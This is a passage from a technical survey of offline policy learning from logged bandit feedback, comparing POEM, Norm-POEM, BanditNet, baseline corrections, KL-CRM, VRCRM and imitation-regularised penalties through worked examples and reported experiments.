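Norm-POEM was significantly better than POEM on all four datasets, by 13–14% on three of them and 4% on TMC. On those three, the ratio alone gave most of the improvement. On TMC, however, the policy learned without the penalty was worse than π0, so self-normalisation did not remove the need for the penalty.

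The average weights support the explanation. They ranged from 1.23 to 5.35 across the datasets for the policies POEM learned. When the experimenters shifted the losses to be positive, POEM's average weights fell to between 0 and 0.27, and its loss on TMC rose to 17.3 out of 22 labels, worse than random guessing. Norm-POEM's average weights stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 on both loss scales, and its test losses barely changed. Norm-POEM also trained faster (228 seconds against 717 on TMC), because POEM kept increasing its parameters to push the probability of every logged success towards 1.

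However, the new standard error can fail where POEM's does not. In the two-action example, A and B appear exactly as often as their propensities predict, so the average weight is 1 for every policy and the ratio equals the IPS estimate. "Always B" still scores -1.00. Its standard error was 0.70 under POEM but is zero under Norm-POEM, because the only records with positive weight are two successes with identical losses. Norm-POEM therefore picks "always B" at every λ, while POEM with λ = 1 keeps the probability of B at 8.4%. About 11% of logs of 100 decisions would cause this problem, because they contain at least one B record and no B failures.

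POEM's worst-case loss scale prevents this, but shifting the losses does not change how the self-normalised estimator ranks policies. The failure is probably rarer when many contexts share one set of parameters, because a policy then cannot easily put all its weight on successes.

POEM's finite-sample bound also does not apply to the ratio, because the bound relies on an average of independent, bounded terms. London and Sandler left the estimator out of their analysis for a similar reason.

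### From a ratio to a baseline

Norm-POEM has to process the whole log at every step, which is impractical for large neural networks. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, proved that no calculation on a single record gives an unbiased gradient of the ratio. If such a calculation existed, replacing one record with another would change the total gradient by an amount that depended only on those two records, but the sum in the denominator makes the change depend on all the other records too.

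Their method, BanditNet, avoids the ratio. Suppose the policy with the lowest self-normalised loss has average weight S. Among policies with that same average weight, dividing by S makes no difference to the ranking, so minimising plain IPS under this constraint finds the same policy. Putting the constraint into the objective with a multiplier b gives

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(δᵢ - b) + bS

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the rest is ordinary IPS with b subtracted from every loss, so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it. Nobody knows S in advance, so BanditNet trains one network for each of several values of b and keeps the one with the lowest self-normalised loss. A larger b makes the losses more negative and so leads to policies with larger average weights.

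Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, with a logging policy that misclassified about 49% of the images. The network's test error fell from 13% to 8.2% as they increased the log from 50,000 to about 250,000 records, approaching the error of the same network trained on full labels. Values of b between 0.8 and 1 worked well. With b = 0, which is plain IPS, the network did worse than the logging policy.

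The losses were 0 for a correct label and 1 for an error, so b = 1 reproduces POEM's scale of -1 to 0. POEM's worst-case shift would therefore already have been a good choice for this dataset, and BanditNet's contribution is a way to find a good shift from the data. The experiment used no variance penalty because CIFAR-10 has no separate validation set for tuning one. The BanditNet paper also suggests using the average weight as a diagnostic. In the paper's runs, the 95% confidence interval for this average lay within 0.974 to 1.026, and any policy with an average outside that range would be suspect.

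Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the best shift directly. They add the baseline b back to the estimate:

L̂_b(π) = b + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(δᵢ - b)

For any fixed b this is unbiased, because the weights average 1 in expectation. Its gradient is the same as BanditNet's, and the same as that of a doubly robust estimator whose regression model predicts b for every action. The three methods therefore differ only in how they choose b. Setting the derivative of the estimate's variance to zero gives the best value:

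b* = E[(w² - w)δ] / E[w² - w]

For "always B" in the two-action example, b* is -0.3, the true loss, and using it as the baseline reduces the standard deviation of the estimate across logs from 0.39 to 0.32. In the recorded log, however, every baseline gives an estimate of -1.00, because the average weight is exactly 1. The error in that log comes from two lucky successes, and a baseline only corrects errors that come from the sum of the weights.

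A second formula minimises the variance of the gradient instead, by averaging the losses with weights proportional to ‖∇π‖²/π0². Gupta and colleagues showed that logged records are enough to compute a variance-optimal baseline, which Joachims and colleagues had thought required fresh samples from the policy being trained.

In simulated recommendation problems with 32 runs each, their gradient baseline learned better policies than BanditNet from small batches. When training used the whole log at each step, their other baseline reached about the same quality as the self-normalised estimator in fewer passes. On real logs from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion retailer, the average relative error of the estimates was 12.8% for IPS, 11.1% for the self-normalised estimator and 10.8% for the optimal baseline. The last two are too close to separate, since their standard deviations were nearly 4 percentage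 points. These baselines make estimates less noisy, but they don't make the learner pessimistic, because it still picks the policy with the best estimate.

### The worst case near the logged data

The second revision of POEM uses distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within some distance of the observed one. An IPS estimate gives each of the n logged records probability 1/n, but another log from the same system would have contained a different mix of cases. The worst-case loss is how high a policy's average loss could be under a slightly different mix.

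Faury and colleagues applied the idea to CRM in 2019. Let qᵢ be a new probability for record i, and uᵢ the record's contribution to the clipped IPS estimate, as before. The worst-case loss of a policy is the largest value of Σᵢ qᵢuᵢ over all distributions q whose divergence from equal probabilities is at most ε. Researchers call this set of distributions a ball of radius ε.

The ball limits how far the records' probabilities can move from 1/n, but not how far the new policy can move from π0. These two distances are easily confused because the chi-square and KL divergences can measure either one. In the two-action example, π0 has a higher worst-case loss than estimated loss, even though its distance from itself is zero, because some of its decisions succeeded and others failed. A policy that avoids every logged action has a worst-case loss of 0 at any radius, however far it is from π0.

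### Why a chi-square ball gives the variance penalty

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, gave a short proof for general losses that applies directly to the contributions uᵢ. We can write each new probability as qᵢ = (1 + hᵢ)/n. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the hᵢ sum to 0. No probability can be negative, so each hᵢ is at least -1. The chi-square divergence from equal probabilities is (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ², which must be at most ε.

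Let ū be the average contribution and V the variance with divisor n. Since the hᵢ sum to 0,

Σᵢ qᵢuᵢ = ū + (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(uᵢ - ū)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most √ε · √V. It reaches that value when hᵢ = √ε (uᵢ - ū)/√V, which raises the probability of records with above-average loss and lowers that of the others. This choice is allowed if no hᵢ falls below -1, or equivalently if

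√ε (ū - minᵢ uᵢ) ≤ √V

When this holds, the worst-case loss is exactly ū + √(εV). Setting ε = λ²/(n - 1) gives L̂_M + λ√(V̂/n), the POEM objective.

The condition is the reason the radius must be small. For "always B" in the example, it holds up to λ = 1.42. At that point the worst-case distribution gives the two successes zero probability, and the worst-case loss is 0. It then stays at 0 however large the ball becomes, because no reweighting can produce an average above the largest contribution. POEM's objective continues to rise, to +0.41 at λ = 2. Duchi and Namkoong show that the variance penalty exceeds the true worst case by at most ε times the range of the contributions. (They define the divergence with an extra factor of 1/2, so their radii are half as large.)

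For π0, the condition holds up to λ = 10.15, which is also where POEM begins to reward policies that avoid the log. The worst-case loss removes that reward. Above the limit, π0 and a policy that avoids the log both score 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. A tie is still a poor basis for a decision, but it is better than favouring the policy that avoids the log, as POEM does.

Variance penalties and chi-square robustness are equivalent only while the radius is small enough for every policy under comparison. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes them as equivalent without stating this condition.

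### The KL version

Faury and colleagues then replaced the chi-square divergence with the KL divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(nqᵢ). (Later methods use the KL divergence between policies instead.) To find the worst case, give the KL constraint a multiplier γ and the condition Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 a multiplier μ, then set the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero:

uᵢ - γ(log(nqᵢ) + 1) - μ = 0

It follows that qᵢ is proportional to exp(uᵢ/γ). Records with higher losses get exponentially more probability, and the temperature γ controls how much more. At a very high temperature, all records count equally, which gives clipped IPS. As γ approaches 0, only the record with the highest loss matters. Because POEM's contributions are never positive, the records that lose probability are successes, especially those with large importance weights.

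Substituting this solution back gives the worst-case loss as a minimum over a single number:

min over γ > 0 of γε + γ log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(uᵢ/γ)]

KL-CRM treats γ as a constant to be tuned and minimises the reweighted loss, Σᵢ uᵢ exp(uᵢ/γ) / Σᵢ exp(uᵢ/γ). But the γ that solves the minimisation depends on the policy, so one constant corresponds to balls of different sizes for different policies. Adaptive KL-CRM updates γ during training. For large γ, a second-order expansion of the logarithm turns the expression above into

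γε + ū + V/(2γ)

which is lowest at γ = √(V/(2ε)). Substituting that value gives ū + √(2εV), so a KL ball of radius ε acts approximately like a chi-square ball of radius 2ε. The published pseudocode omits the division by n when it computes V. That makes the temperature √n times too high for a given ε, though tuning ε can compensate on a log of fixed size.

The expansion is less reliable when a few records have very large contributions. The table compares the three calculations in the two-action example, with radii that correspond to λ = 1.

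| Policy | Estimated loss | Chi-square ball | KL ball, exact | KL ball, adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | -0.51 | -0.46 | -0.46 | -0.46 |
| Always B | -1.00 | -0.30 | -0.38 | -0.49 |

All three agree on π0, whose contributions are small. For "always B", the adaptive rule sets the temperature too high, so it penalises too little and ranks the worse policy first. A larger ε would correct the order here, so the method depends on tuning, as POEM does.

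### Results against POEM

Faury and colleagues used POEM's published code and protocol, and optimised every method with L-BFGS. The table gives test Hamming losses averaged over 20 runs. Swaminathan and Joachims call the RCV1 dataset LYRL.

| Dataset | π0 | Clipped IPS | POEM | KL-CRM | Adaptive KL-CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.529 | 1.163 | 1.157 | 1.146 | 1.128 |
| Yeast | 5.542 | 4.658 | 4.535 | 4.604 | 4.553 |
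| RCV1 | 1.462 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.783 |
| TMC | 3.435 | 2.776 | 2.191 | 2.136 | 2.126 |

Adaptive KL-CRM improved on POEM by 15% on RCV1, but by only 3% on TMC and 2.5% on Scene, and it did slightly worse than POEM on Yeast. With a fixed temperature, KL-CRM beat POEM on two datasets and lost on two, so the adaptive rule seems to help despite its crude approximation.

Faury and colleagues did not test Norm-POEM, but its losses were published from separate runs of nearly the same protocol. Norm-POEM's losses are lower than those of adaptive KL-CRM on Scene (1.045), Yeast (3.876) and TMC (2.072), and slightly higher on RCV1 (0.799). POEM's score on Yeast differed by only 0.015 between the two papers, so the gap of 0.68 between Norm-POEM and adaptive KL-CRM on that dataset is unlikely to be chance. Correcting the sum of the weights probably helped more on these datasets than changing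 the shape of the penalty. Faury and colleagues suggested combining the two but left this to future work.

### Large logs and asymptotic certificates

The team also varied the size of the log on Scene and Yeast by making between 1 and 256 passes through the training set. The KL methods did better than POEM on small logs, but the difference disappeared on large ones. This is expected because the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the temperature grows with √n and each uᵢ/γ becomes small. The second-order expansion is then accurate, and only the mean and variance of the contributions matter. The same holds for other smooth divergences, as the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, because near equal probabilities they all have approximately the shape of the chi-square divergence. The penalty also shrinks like 1/√n, so every method eventually approaches clipped IPS.

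The guarantees in the 2019 paper are also asymptotic. With ε set to a quantile of the chi-square distribution divided by n, the worst-case loss is at least the expected clipped loss with the chosen probability, in the limit of an infinite log. This follows from a limit theorem in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), which does not establish that probability for a log of a given size. A guarantee at any sample size would follow if the ball contained the true distribution, but the ball contains only reweightings of the recorded cases. If contexts vary continuously, nearly every future case is missing from the log, so the true distribution lies outside the ball at every radius.

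It also applies to each policy separately, so unlike POEM's theorem, it does not protect against the optimiser's curse. Faury and colleagues note that a guarantee for the selected policy exists when there are finitely many possible cases. Duchi and Namkoong prove finite-sample guarantees for chi-square balls under more general conditions, but their guarantees need an additional term proportional to 1/n, with a constant that depends on the range of the losses and the class of policies. This term serves the same purpose as the third term in POEM's bound.

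### Combining the two revisions

In *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019) search for the distribution with the worst expected result among those that make the log reasonably likely and give the importance weights an average of exactly 1, as the true distribution does. They measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the observed distribution to the alternative, so the alternative can include a case that never appeared in the log. The worst case needs at most one such addition, which is a failure with the largest or smallest possible weight.

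With that addition, the alternative distribution can move probability from the two lucky successes of "always B" to an unrecorded failure of B while keeping the average weight at 1. At the default confidence level of 95%, the worst-case loss is -0.38 for "always B" and -0.41 for π0. The method therefore ranks π0 above "always B" with no penalty to tune, whereas Norm-POEM selects "always B" on the same log at every λ.

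These intervals are also asymptotic, so Karampatziakis and colleagues measured how often they contained the true value. On logs made from 40 classification datasets, the 95% intervals contained it 97.5% of the time. Intervals based on a normal approximation had almost the same width but contained it only 91.2% of the time. They then trained policies to optimise the pessimistic end of the interval, using seven kinds of logging policy on each dataset, and compared them with a strong baseline learner. Of the 280 comparisons, the new method won 99, the baseline won 28, and 153 showed no significant difference. For one kind of logging policy, which drew its actions from 32 models trained on resampled data, the baseline won on 10 datasets and lost on 4.

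## VRCRM: replacing the variance with a divergence from the logging policy

POEM can select a policy far from π0 because its penalty is computed only from the recorded actions. In *Variance Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization via Variational Divergence Minimization*, Wu and Wang (2018) replaced the sample variance with d2, the second-order divergence between the two policies. Their method, VRCRM, controls the variance only through an upper bound. In *A Simpler Alternative to Variational Regularized Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Bakker, Gupta and Oosterhuis (2024) reimplemented VRCRM but could not reproduce its results. The details here of VRCRM's objective, coefficient and training steps come from their description.

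### Bounding the variance by d2

Since no squared loss exceeds 1, Var(wδ) ≤ E[w²δ²] ≤ E[w²] = d2, and the variance of the IPS estimate is at most d2/n. Bernstein's inequality turns any upper limit on the variance into a confidence bound. For one policy fixed in advance, whose weights never exceed W, it gives, with probability at least 1 - φ,

L(π) ≤ L̂(π) + √(2 d2 ln(1/φ) / n) + 2W ln(1/φ) / (3n)

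VRCRM builds on the importance-weighting bounds of Cortes and colleagues, who proved guarantees for bounded weights and for unbounded weights with a finite second moment. They consider the unbounded case more common. Other estimators share IPS's dependence on large weights. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* shows that without a reliable model of the rewards, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor.

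Dropping the last term of the bound leaves the VRCRM objective:

minimise L̂(π) + λ √(d2(π) / n)

Bernstein's inequality gives λ = √(2 ln(1/φ)), which is 2.45 at 95% confidence. For losses of magnitude up to L, Bakker and colleagues give the coefficient as √(2L ln(1/φ)). The L should be outside the root, because doubling every loss doubles the error of the estimate, but the two forms are equal when L is 1.

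They also write that minimising this objective minimises the true loss with probability 1 - φ. This claim is too strong, because the bound covers only a single policy fixed in advance. For a thousand candidates, ln(1/φ) becomes ln(1000/φ), which raises the coefficient to 4.45 at 95% confidence. The dropped term can also matter. For "always B" in the two-action example, it is about 1.0 at the same confidence level, as large as the whole range of losses.

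Replacing the variance with d2 also gives up an advantage of POEM's bound. As London and Sandler note, when the sample variance is small enough, the margin in POEM's bound shrinks like 1/n. Since d2 is never less than 1, the VRCRM margin cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, even for the logging policy π0.

### What the penalty no longer uses

The new penalty depends on the two policies' action probabilities, not on the recorded losses. Suppose the log of 100 decisions again has two B records. The standard error that POEM computes for "always B" is 0.70 if both succeeded, 0.50 if one did and 0 if neither did. The divergence bound is √(50/100), or 0.71, in all three cases.

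The divergence penalty prevents a run of identical outcomes from making a poorly supported policy look certain, as happened with POEM when both B records were successes and a success had loss 0 instead of -1. With λ = 1, the best policy for this log is the same mixture whether a success has loss 0 or -1. The IPS part of the objective generally depends on the loss scale, but the scale doesn't change the best policy here because the average weight in this log is 1 for every policy.

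The disadvantage is that the penalty is large for any policy far from the logging policy, even one whose estimate varies little. If B succeeded only 1% of the time, the estimate for "always B" would have a standard deviation of 0.07 across logs of 100 decisions, and the bound would be ten times that.

Wu and Wang present the change partly as a way to save computation, because training no longer needs a pass through the whole log to compute the sample variance. The divergence is an average over contexts, so a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. VRCRM minimises the divergence itself rather than its square root, which is not an average and would bring back a milder form of POEM's difficulty.

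### The two-action example again

If a policy takes B with probability q, then

d2 = 1 + (q - 0.02)² / 0.0196

This equals 1 for π0 and 50 for "always B". With λ = 1, "always B" scores -1.00 + 0.71 = -0.29 and π0 scores -0.51 + 0.10 = -0.41. The best policy takes B 15.7% of the time and scores -0.44. The table compares the best mixtures under the two penalties.

| λ | Probability of B, POEM | Probability of B, d2 penalty | True loss, POEM | True loss, d2 penalty |
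|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | -0.30 | -0.30 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 38% | -0.46 | -0.42 |
| 1 | 8.4% | 16% | -0.48 | -0.47 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 7.2% | -0.49 | -0.49 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.0% | -0.50 | -0.49 |

The divergence penalty is larger than POEM's for every policy in the example, yet it allows a bigger move towards the worse action, because the choice of policy depends on how fast the penalty rises rather than how large it is. Since d2 has its minimum at π0, small steps away from π0 barely increase the divergence penalty. POEM's standard error is already rising at π0 because both B records were successes with large weights.

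Using d2 - 1 in place of d2 would remove this allowance. The estimated improvement over π0 is the average of (w - 1)δ, and each term has variance at most E[(w - 1)²] = d2 - 1. In the example, every mixture that takes B more often than π0 has an estimated improvement of exactly 0.7 × √((d2 - 1)/n). A learner with this penalty would therefore keep π0 for any λ above 0.7. That is the right decision here, but the learner would also miss real improvements until the log contained enough evidence for them.

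### Estimating the divergence with an adversarial network

Computing d2 exactly requires π0's probability for every action in each context, but a log usually records only the propensity of the action taken. VRCRM therefore estimates the divergence from samples, using a variant of the generative adversarial network called an f-GAN. An f-GAN trains one network to produce samples and a second to measure how they differ from real ones. In VRCRM, the first network is the new policy, and the logged actions are the real samples.

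The second network computes a number T(x, a) for each context and action. A square is never negative, so (w - T/2)² ≥ 0, and expanding it gives

w² ≥ wT - T²/4

Averaging both sides over actions from π0 turns the left side into d2. On the right, the average of wT under π0 is simply the average of T under π, so

d2 ≥ E_π[T] - E_π0[T²]/4

Estimating the two averages on the right does not require π0's probabilities, only logged actions for one and actions drawn from the new policy for the other. The two sides are equal when T = 2w, so training T to maximise the right side brings that side closer to d2. The gap between the sides is E_π0[(w - T/2)²], so the network is in effect fitting a regression to the importance weights.

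Drawing an action from the policy is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through, so VRCRM approximates it with Gumbel-softmax. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each action's log probability and taking the action with the highest total gives an exact sample from the policy. Gumbel-softmax replaces this last step with a softmax over the totals after dividing them by a temperature. The result is a blend of actions that varies smoothly with the policy's parameters. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single action but makes the gradients noisier.

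Training alternates between the two parts of the objective:

1. Take one optimisation step that lowers the IPS estimate.
2. Train T to raise the divergence estimate, comparing logged actions with actions drawn from the current policy.
3. Update the policy to lower that estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated divergence falls below t/N, where t is a chosen threshold and N the batch size, or until the number of iterations reaches a limit. Then return to step 1.

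None of these steps uses λ. The threshold t makes the procedure resemble minimising the IPS estimate under a cap on the divergence, which can select the same policies as a penalty weighted by λ. In the example, capping d2 at 1.96 selects the same mixture as λ = 1. But Bakker and colleagues define d2 so that it is never below 1, so t has to be larger than the batch size. With a smaller t, only an underestimate of the divergence could satisfy the stopping rule, unless the code measures the chi-square divergence, d2 - 1.

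### Why a lower bound on the divergence is not enough

A guarantee on the true loss needs a penalty at least as large as the one in the confidence bound. Apart from sampling error, the network's estimate is at most d2 for any fixed T, so the resulting penalty may be too small, and the estimated loss plus the penalty may then be less than the true loss. Bakker and colleagues conclude that minimising the lower bound loses the theoretical guarantee.

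The two-action example shows how easily this could happen. For "always B", the true weights are 50 on B and 0 on A. Suppose the network estimates the weight on A correctly but estimates the weight on B as 10, so that T is 20 on B. The estimated divergence is then 20 - 0.02 × 20²/4 = 18 instead of 50. With λ = 1, the penalty falls from 0.71 to 0.42 and the objective from -0.29 to -0.58. This is lower than π0's objective of -0.41, so the learner picks "always B", whose true loss is -0.30.

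Such errors are likely to occur where they do the most damage, because the largest weights belong to actions that π0 rarely took, and these have the fewest logged samples from which to learn T. Training the policy to lower the estimated divergence can also move it towards actions whose weights the network underestimates, without bringing it any closer to π0. The optimiser's curse therefore affects the penalty as well as the estimated loss.

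Finite samples can also make the estimate too high. If the new policy takes an action that the log does not contain, raising T for that action increases the first average and leaves the second unchanged, so only the limits of the network keep the estimate from growing indefinitely. With Gumbel-softmax, a sample from the policy is a blend of actions while a logged action is a single one, so a network might separate the two by that difference even if the policies were identical. Neither kind of error restores the guarantee, because the learner cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

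### Summing over all the actions

Bakker and colleagues proposed dispensing with the second network and computing the divergence directly from the logged contexts:

d̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ)² / π0(a | xᵢ)

The inner sum covers every action, including those that π0 did not take in that context. For a fixed policy, this estimate is unbiased, and its only error comes from the finite sample of contexts. It needs no recorded losses, so it could also use contexts with no recorded outcome.

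A cheaper estimate would average the squared importance weights over the logged actions:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ²

This estimate also has expectation d2, and it needs only the logged propensities. But a policy that avoids every logged action has zero weight on every sample, so its estimated divergence is zero, which is less than the true divergence of π0 from itself. With this estimate, the penalty has the same fault as POEM's.

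In the earlier example, π0 chooses action C once in a thousand decisions, and C does not appear in the log. Under the average of squared weights, "always C" has an objective of 0 at every λ. Once λ exceeds about 5.15, every mixture of A and B has a positive objective, so the learner chooses C. The threshold for POEM was 10.15, so this divergence penalty favours avoiding the logged actions at a smaller λ. Under the full sum, "always C" has a d2 of 1,000 and a penalty of 3.16λ, compared with 0.1λ for π0, so a larger λ moves the learner towards π0, as intended.

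The full sum also makes d2 infinite if π gives any probability to an action that π0 never takes. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so every candidate would have an infinite penalty unless engineers removed those actions before training.

The drawback is that the operators must keep π0 itself, or at least its full set of probabilities for each context, and the computation grows with the number of actions. But if both policies choose labels independently of one another given the context, as in POEM's experiments, the sum over millions of label sets factorises into a product of two-term sums, one per label. d2 is then easy to compute, but it can still grow quickly. If π0 includes each of 22 labels with probability 50% and the new policy raises each probability to 72%, d2 is about 49, nearly the value for "always B".

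### The original results and the failed reproduction

Wu and Wang trained neural-network policies and reported "significant improvement over conventional baseline algorithms", which they described as consistent with their theory. They tested the policies on multi-label classification, the kind of task Swaminathan and Joachims had used for POEM.

Bakker and colleagues could not reproduce the reported results in that setting, using the same datasets and the published code. They found two problems in the code. It used the same Adam optimiser for the IPS step and the adversarial step. Adam uses running averages of past gradients to set the size and direction of its next update, so information from one step leaked into the other. The code also left out the threshold on the divergence, so the strength of the penalty depended on the learning rates and the number of iterations. Restoring the threshold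 did not improve performance on the validation data.

The 2018 results could still be correct despite this failure. The original paper gave the learning rates and the general design of the networks but not the layer sizes, so the team had to find the remaining settings by tuning or by reading the code, and different settings might have worked better. The new experiments are stronger evidence against the adversarial estimate because they test it by itself.

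For these experiments, Bakker's team used the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public toolkit for simulating recommendation logs. They made three synthetic problems, with 10, 25 and 50 actions, in which a correct choice earned a reward of 1 and any other choice 0. The logs held between 10,000 and 150,000 records, and the team ran each experiment ten times.

One experiment removed the IPS step and trained policies only to minimise the divergence. The optimal policy is then π0, so the trained policy should earn about the same reward. Policies trained with the direct sum came close to π0's reward on all three problems, and larger logs brought them closer, although the differences were still statistically significant. Policies trained with the adversarial network did not match π0 on any problem. More data made their results less variable in some cases but did not bring them closer to π0.

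Reward is an indirect measure here, since two quite different policies can earn the same amount. The direct method's close match to π0's reward is therefore weaker evidence than the adversarial method's failure to match it, because a policy that earns a different reward cannot be π0. A penalty that fails to recover π0 when it is the whole objective is unlikely to keep a learner near π0 when it is traded off against the IPS estimate.

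In a comparison of the full methods on the problem with 25 actions, VRCRM did significantly worse than π0, so an operator would have earned more reward by keeping π0 than by deploying VRCRM's policy. The direct penalty and POEM both performed about as well as plain IPS but did not beat it.

That tie is weak evidence about whether a divergence penalty is useful, because the logs were probably too large for any penalty to matter much. If π0 chose uniformly among 25 actions, a policy that always took one action in each context would have a d2 of 25. With 10,000 records, √(d2/n) would be 0.05, and with 150,000 it would be 0.013. Smaller logs, or a π0 that strongly favoured a few actions, would have been a better test. The experiments show that the direct estimate avoids the harm done by the adversarial one. Bakker and colleagues mention similar findings for search ranking, where penalties on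 action probabilities also appear.

*Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) derived a single bound that covers the common ways of limiting importance weights, to compare them on equal terms. In its experiments, the standard techniques were effective, contrary to what the paper calls common understanding. This gives some reason not to expect much from a more elaborate penalty.

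A chi-square penalty can also arise without anyone estimating a divergence. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a method for training language models that uses the average reward in each update in place of a normalising term that is hard to estimate from a few sampled responses. The paper proves that this substitution amounts to penalising a mixture of the KL and chi-square divergences, and that the chi-square part restrains large changes in probability, especially when expected rewards are low.

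## Imitation and prior penalties: KL divergence and distance between parameters

The d2 penalty needs π0's probability for every action, but many logs hold only the chosen action's, and some hold no propensities at all because nobody built the system to save them. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, proposed a penalty that engineers can estimate from any of these logs. It is the KL divergence from the logging policy to the new one, with the average taken over π0's actions:

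KL(π0 ‖ π) = E_π0[ln(π0/π)] = -E_π0[ln w]

The penalty is large when the new policy gives a low probability to actions that π0 often takes. A learner that minimised only this penalty would learn to imitate π0.

### Three estimates for three kinds of log

The form of the estimate depends on which probabilities the log contains:

- *Every action's probability.* Average -Σₐ π0(a | xᵢ) ln w(xᵢ, a) over the recorded contexts.
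- *Only the chosen action's probability.* Average -ln wᵢ over the records.
- *No probabilities.* Average -ln π(aᵢ | xᵢ) over the records. This differs from the average of -ln wᵢ by a constant that does not depend on π, so both lead to the same policy.

All three fix POEM's tendency to favour policies that give logged actions low probability. Suppose a learner moves a share c of its policy's probability to an action that is not in the log. The probability of every logged action is then multiplied by 1 - c. This adds -ln(1 - c) to the penalty, which grows without bound as c approaches 1.

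Estimates that use only the chosen actions have the opposite weakness. In the earlier log of ten contexts and ten equally likely actions, the policy that copies every logged action has a weight of 10 on each record. Its estimated divergence is -ln 10, or about -2.3, which is lower than the estimate of 0 for π0 itself, although a true KL divergence is never negative. Summing over all actions gives an infinite divergence for the same policy. A flexible learner with a sparse log could therefore lower its penalty by memorising the log, unless the log records every action's probability so that the full sum can be used.

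### Why the penalty approximates a variance

Near π0 the weights are close to 1, and a Taylor expansion of the logarithm gives

ln w = (w - 1) - (w - 1)²/2 + …

The weights average 1 under π0, so the first term disappears when we take the average. What remains is

KL(π0 ‖ π) ≈ E_π0[(w - 1)²]/2 = (d2 - 1)/2

which is half the variance of the weights. The earlier limit on the variance of the estimated improvement over π0, (d2 - 1)/n, is therefore roughly 2 KL(π0 ‖ π)/n. Unlike POEM's standard error, this approximation needs no estimate of the policy's own loss, which Ma and colleagues regard as its main advantage.

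The theorem adds a remainder B to cover the rest of the expansion. Its printed condition compares the KL divergence with the full variance of the weights, while the proof compares it with half the variance. The printed inequality still holds, but B is then not a small correction, because it must be at least about half the variance even very close to π0.

The approximation fails when some weights are large. The series converges only for weights up to 2, and beyond that the square grows far faster than the logarithm. Suppose π0 takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, and a new policy takes it half the time and otherwise behaves like π0. IPS is unreliable for policies like this one. Here d2 is about 2,500, but KL(π0 ‖ π) is only 0.69. If π0 took the action once in a million decisions, d2 would be about 250,000 and KL(π0 ‖ π) would still be 0.69.

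Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion needs bounded moments and may fail, for example, when a rare action always succeeds. They consider bounded moments a reasonable assumption for methods that already control the variance, including their own penalty. That argument is partly circular, because the penalty controls the variance only if the expansion is a good approximation.

### The two directions

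KL(π ‖ π0) swaps the roles of the policies and averages ln w over the new policy's actions. For the two-action example, where π0 takes B 2% of the time, the table compares the KL divergence in both directions with half the variance of the weights.

| Probability of B | Half the variance of w | KL(π0 ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always A) | 0.010 | infinite | 0.020 |
| 3% | 0.0026 | 0.0019 | 0.0022 |
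| 8.4% | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 24.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 100% (always B) | 24.5 | infinite | 3.9 |

The three measures are similar at 3% but differ after that. KL(π0 ‖ π) is infinite for "always A", even though that policy has one of the most reliable estimates in the example and drops only the worse action. KL(π ‖ π0) ranks the policies correctly, with a penalty of 0.02 for "always A" and 3.9 for "always B". But both directions of KL understate how quickly the variance grows as a policy moves towards B.

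The direction of the KL divergence also affects which policy a learner chooses. A learner that minimises the IPS estimate plus 0.5 times the divergence takes B 14% of the time under KL(π0 ‖ π) and 5% under KL(π ‖ π0), so the direction that imitates π0 allows a larger move towards the rare action. It also leaves more probability on a rare action that performs badly. If both B records had failed, a learner with a coefficient of 0.1 would take B 0.3% of the time under KL(π0 ‖ π) and 0.01% under KL(π ‖ π0).

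Language-model fine-tuning commonly penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The reference need not be the policy that produced the data. When they differ, staying close to the reference limits how much the model changes but doesn't keep the importance weights close to 1 or make an IPS estimate reliable.

### Learning without propensities

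A penalty that works without propensities is of little use if the rest of the objective needs them. Ma and colleagues therefore also replaced the IPS estimate. They work with rewards r = -δ, which lie between 0 and 1 here. Since ln w ≤ w - 1, the average of r ln w is never more than the estimated improvement, which is the average of r(w - 1). Maximising this lower bound is a cautious substitute for maximising the improvement itself. The propensities now contribute only a constant, and adding the imitation penalty with coefficient ε gives

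maximise (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ + ε) ln π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

This is ordinary classification of the logged actions, with more weight on the successes. The KL divergence also limits how far the lower bound can fall short of the true improvement.

In a single context, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to its frequency in the log multiplied by the sum of its average reward and ε. In the two-action log with two lucky successes for B, the learner chooses B 3.9% of the time with no penalty and 2.7% with ε = 0.8, so the lower bound keeps B's probability low even without the penalty. It also does this when B is the better action. If B truly succeeds 90% of the time, a large log raises its probability only from 2% to about 3.5%, whereas POEM with λ = 1 and 10,000 records switches to B completely. A variant of the lower bound that uses the propensities does hardly better, at 3.6%.

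### Experiments with imitation

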